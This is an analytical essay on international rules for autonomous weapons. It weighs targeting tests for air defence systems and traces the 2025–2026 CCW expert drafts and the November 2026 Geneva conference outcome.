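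Armed forces would give up more under the second test than under the first. It would stop weapons from attacking tanks, warships or crewed radars on their own, and such attacks are some of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. The test would restrict the defence of a ship less. By the horizon formula, a frigate with its antenna at 16 m can detect a jet flying at 30 m from about 39 km away. At 250 m/s the jet needs more than two and a half minutes to arrive, so an officer has some time to approve a shot. If the jet launches a missile from farther out, the ship's gun may engage the missile automatically because nobody is aboard it.

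### People in, near and behind the objects

The most common objection to machine-only rules is that the objects can have people inside. Supporters reply that the law already allows armies to attack a tank with its crew inside. But the crew can surrender, and a weapon that identifies tanks only by their shape and heat will not respond to a white flag. Anyone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill should therefore prefer the uninhabited test.

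Another objection is that sensors misidentify objects. Neither test would have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the computer had labelled it a missile, which is both military and uninhabited. A better rule would apply to the evidence behind the label. It could let a weapon fire automatically only at tracks with positive evidence that nobody is aboard, and treat all others as inhabited.

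Such a rule would suit the time available fairly well. The fastest missile in the frigate example gives the crew only 30 seconds, but it is also the easiest to identify, because no piloted aircraft flies at 850 m/s a few metres above the sea. The slower missile flies much as a jet might, but it gives them 86 seconds, which leaves a little time for a person to look. The rule would work less well in a massed attack by slow missiles, when the crew could not check every track. Commanders would then have to accept more risk either to the ship or to friendly pilots.

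Civilians may also be near a legitimate target. The ICRC has suggested using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, which avoids this problem at sea or in an empty desert. That restriction cannot work for Iron Dome or the guns that protect Ukrainian cities, because they are there to protect civilians. Commanders in those places have to compare the harm from falling wreckage with the harm from a rocket or drone that gets through. They can do much of this in advance, for instance by ruling out fire in directions where stray rounds would land on housing.

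Enemies may exploit any rule they know about. They could put prisoners or civilians beside a radar, where an autonomous weapon would not notice them. They could also move soldiers in ordinary lorries, which a weapon limited to objects that are military by nature may not attack. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but that does little to protect the people beside the radar. Short searches and a camera that somebody is watching would protect them better. The lorries are less of a problem, because a machine-only rule limits only what a weapon may attack by itself, and a person can still identify the soldiers and order a strike.

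A test that allowed automatic fire only at uninhabited targets would also encourage attackers to put a token crew on an attack boat, so that automatic guns would not be allowed to fire at it. This would delay the defence but not prevent it, because boats are slow enough for a person to approve the shot. Attackers could not do the same with cruise missiles, against which automatic fire is most necessary, because a cruise missile cannot carry a crew.

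### The Geneva text

Governments have discussed these ideas since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states normally decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could therefore write rules without deciding whether the result would be a treaty.

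GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target parameters. A Phalanx or Patriot operating automatically would therefore count, even if somebody was watching. The draft had no exemption for defensive systems, although it left room for "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

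The draft would have banned only autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and the use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians, both of which existing law already forbids. For other autonomous weapons, it said that states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A ship's gun with a fixed range and an off switch could meet those conditions with little change.

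The draft also did not expressly ban the targeting of people. One clause would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but a government could argue that this still allowed them to target soldiers, because the clause's stated purpose was to protect civilians and lawyers commonly speak of military "objectives". The verb "should" weakened the clause further. In a statement republished by Sharing4Good as *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots listed a ban on systems that target people among the elements missing from the experts' draft.

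Some of the draft's less prominent clauses address the record of air defence more directly. Under these clauses, states should test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators in the weapons' limits, provide understandable displays and reduce automation bias. States must also have a way to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. A requirement for realistic tests and proper training would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 more than a limit to military objects, which the crews believed they were obeying.

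### The last week of drafting

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without operator intervention, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The December definition did not depend on loss of life. A government might now argue that a gun built only to stop rockets falls outside the new definition, since destroying a rocket kills nobody. The argument is weaker for Patriot, which can kill a pilot whether or not its crew intends to.

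Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, sees a different problem in the new definition, which covers components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one radar may find a target, a second may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Sari argues that nobody could say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon, and that a sensor might need a legal review merely because it could contribute to an attack. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant much the same as the old. The difference could be considerable for air defences that share tracks between batteries and radar planes.

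Another late change was the removal of a paragraph. In a session on 3 September, transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the removal, saying the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other matters. The December draft had told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

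According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had forced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Because of these changes, the December wording on targets and areas is only a rough guide to what governments finally accepted. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report left out some of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

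### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries in support. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

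Supporters disagreed mainly about speed. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is an addition to the convention that binds the states that accept it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

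The United States and Russia opposed a commitment to binding rules. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States has also said that existing law is enough. Their position is partly persuasive for air defence, since existing law already permits firing at a missile and prohibits firing at an airliner that poses no threat. But existing law does not limit autonomous weapons to machine targets, so relying on it leaves each government free to let weapons select enemy soldiers if it believes they can do so lawfully.

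On 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts would continue drafting an instrument until 2028, but it did not authorise negotiations on a protocol. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) reports that the conference asked the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

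The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). In the ministry's favour, the task has changed from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But if the experts keep working by consensus, the governments that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 can also block a recommendation for binding rules in 2028.

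Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. They would then not need American or Russian consent to write a clear prohibition on targeting people, but it would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty.
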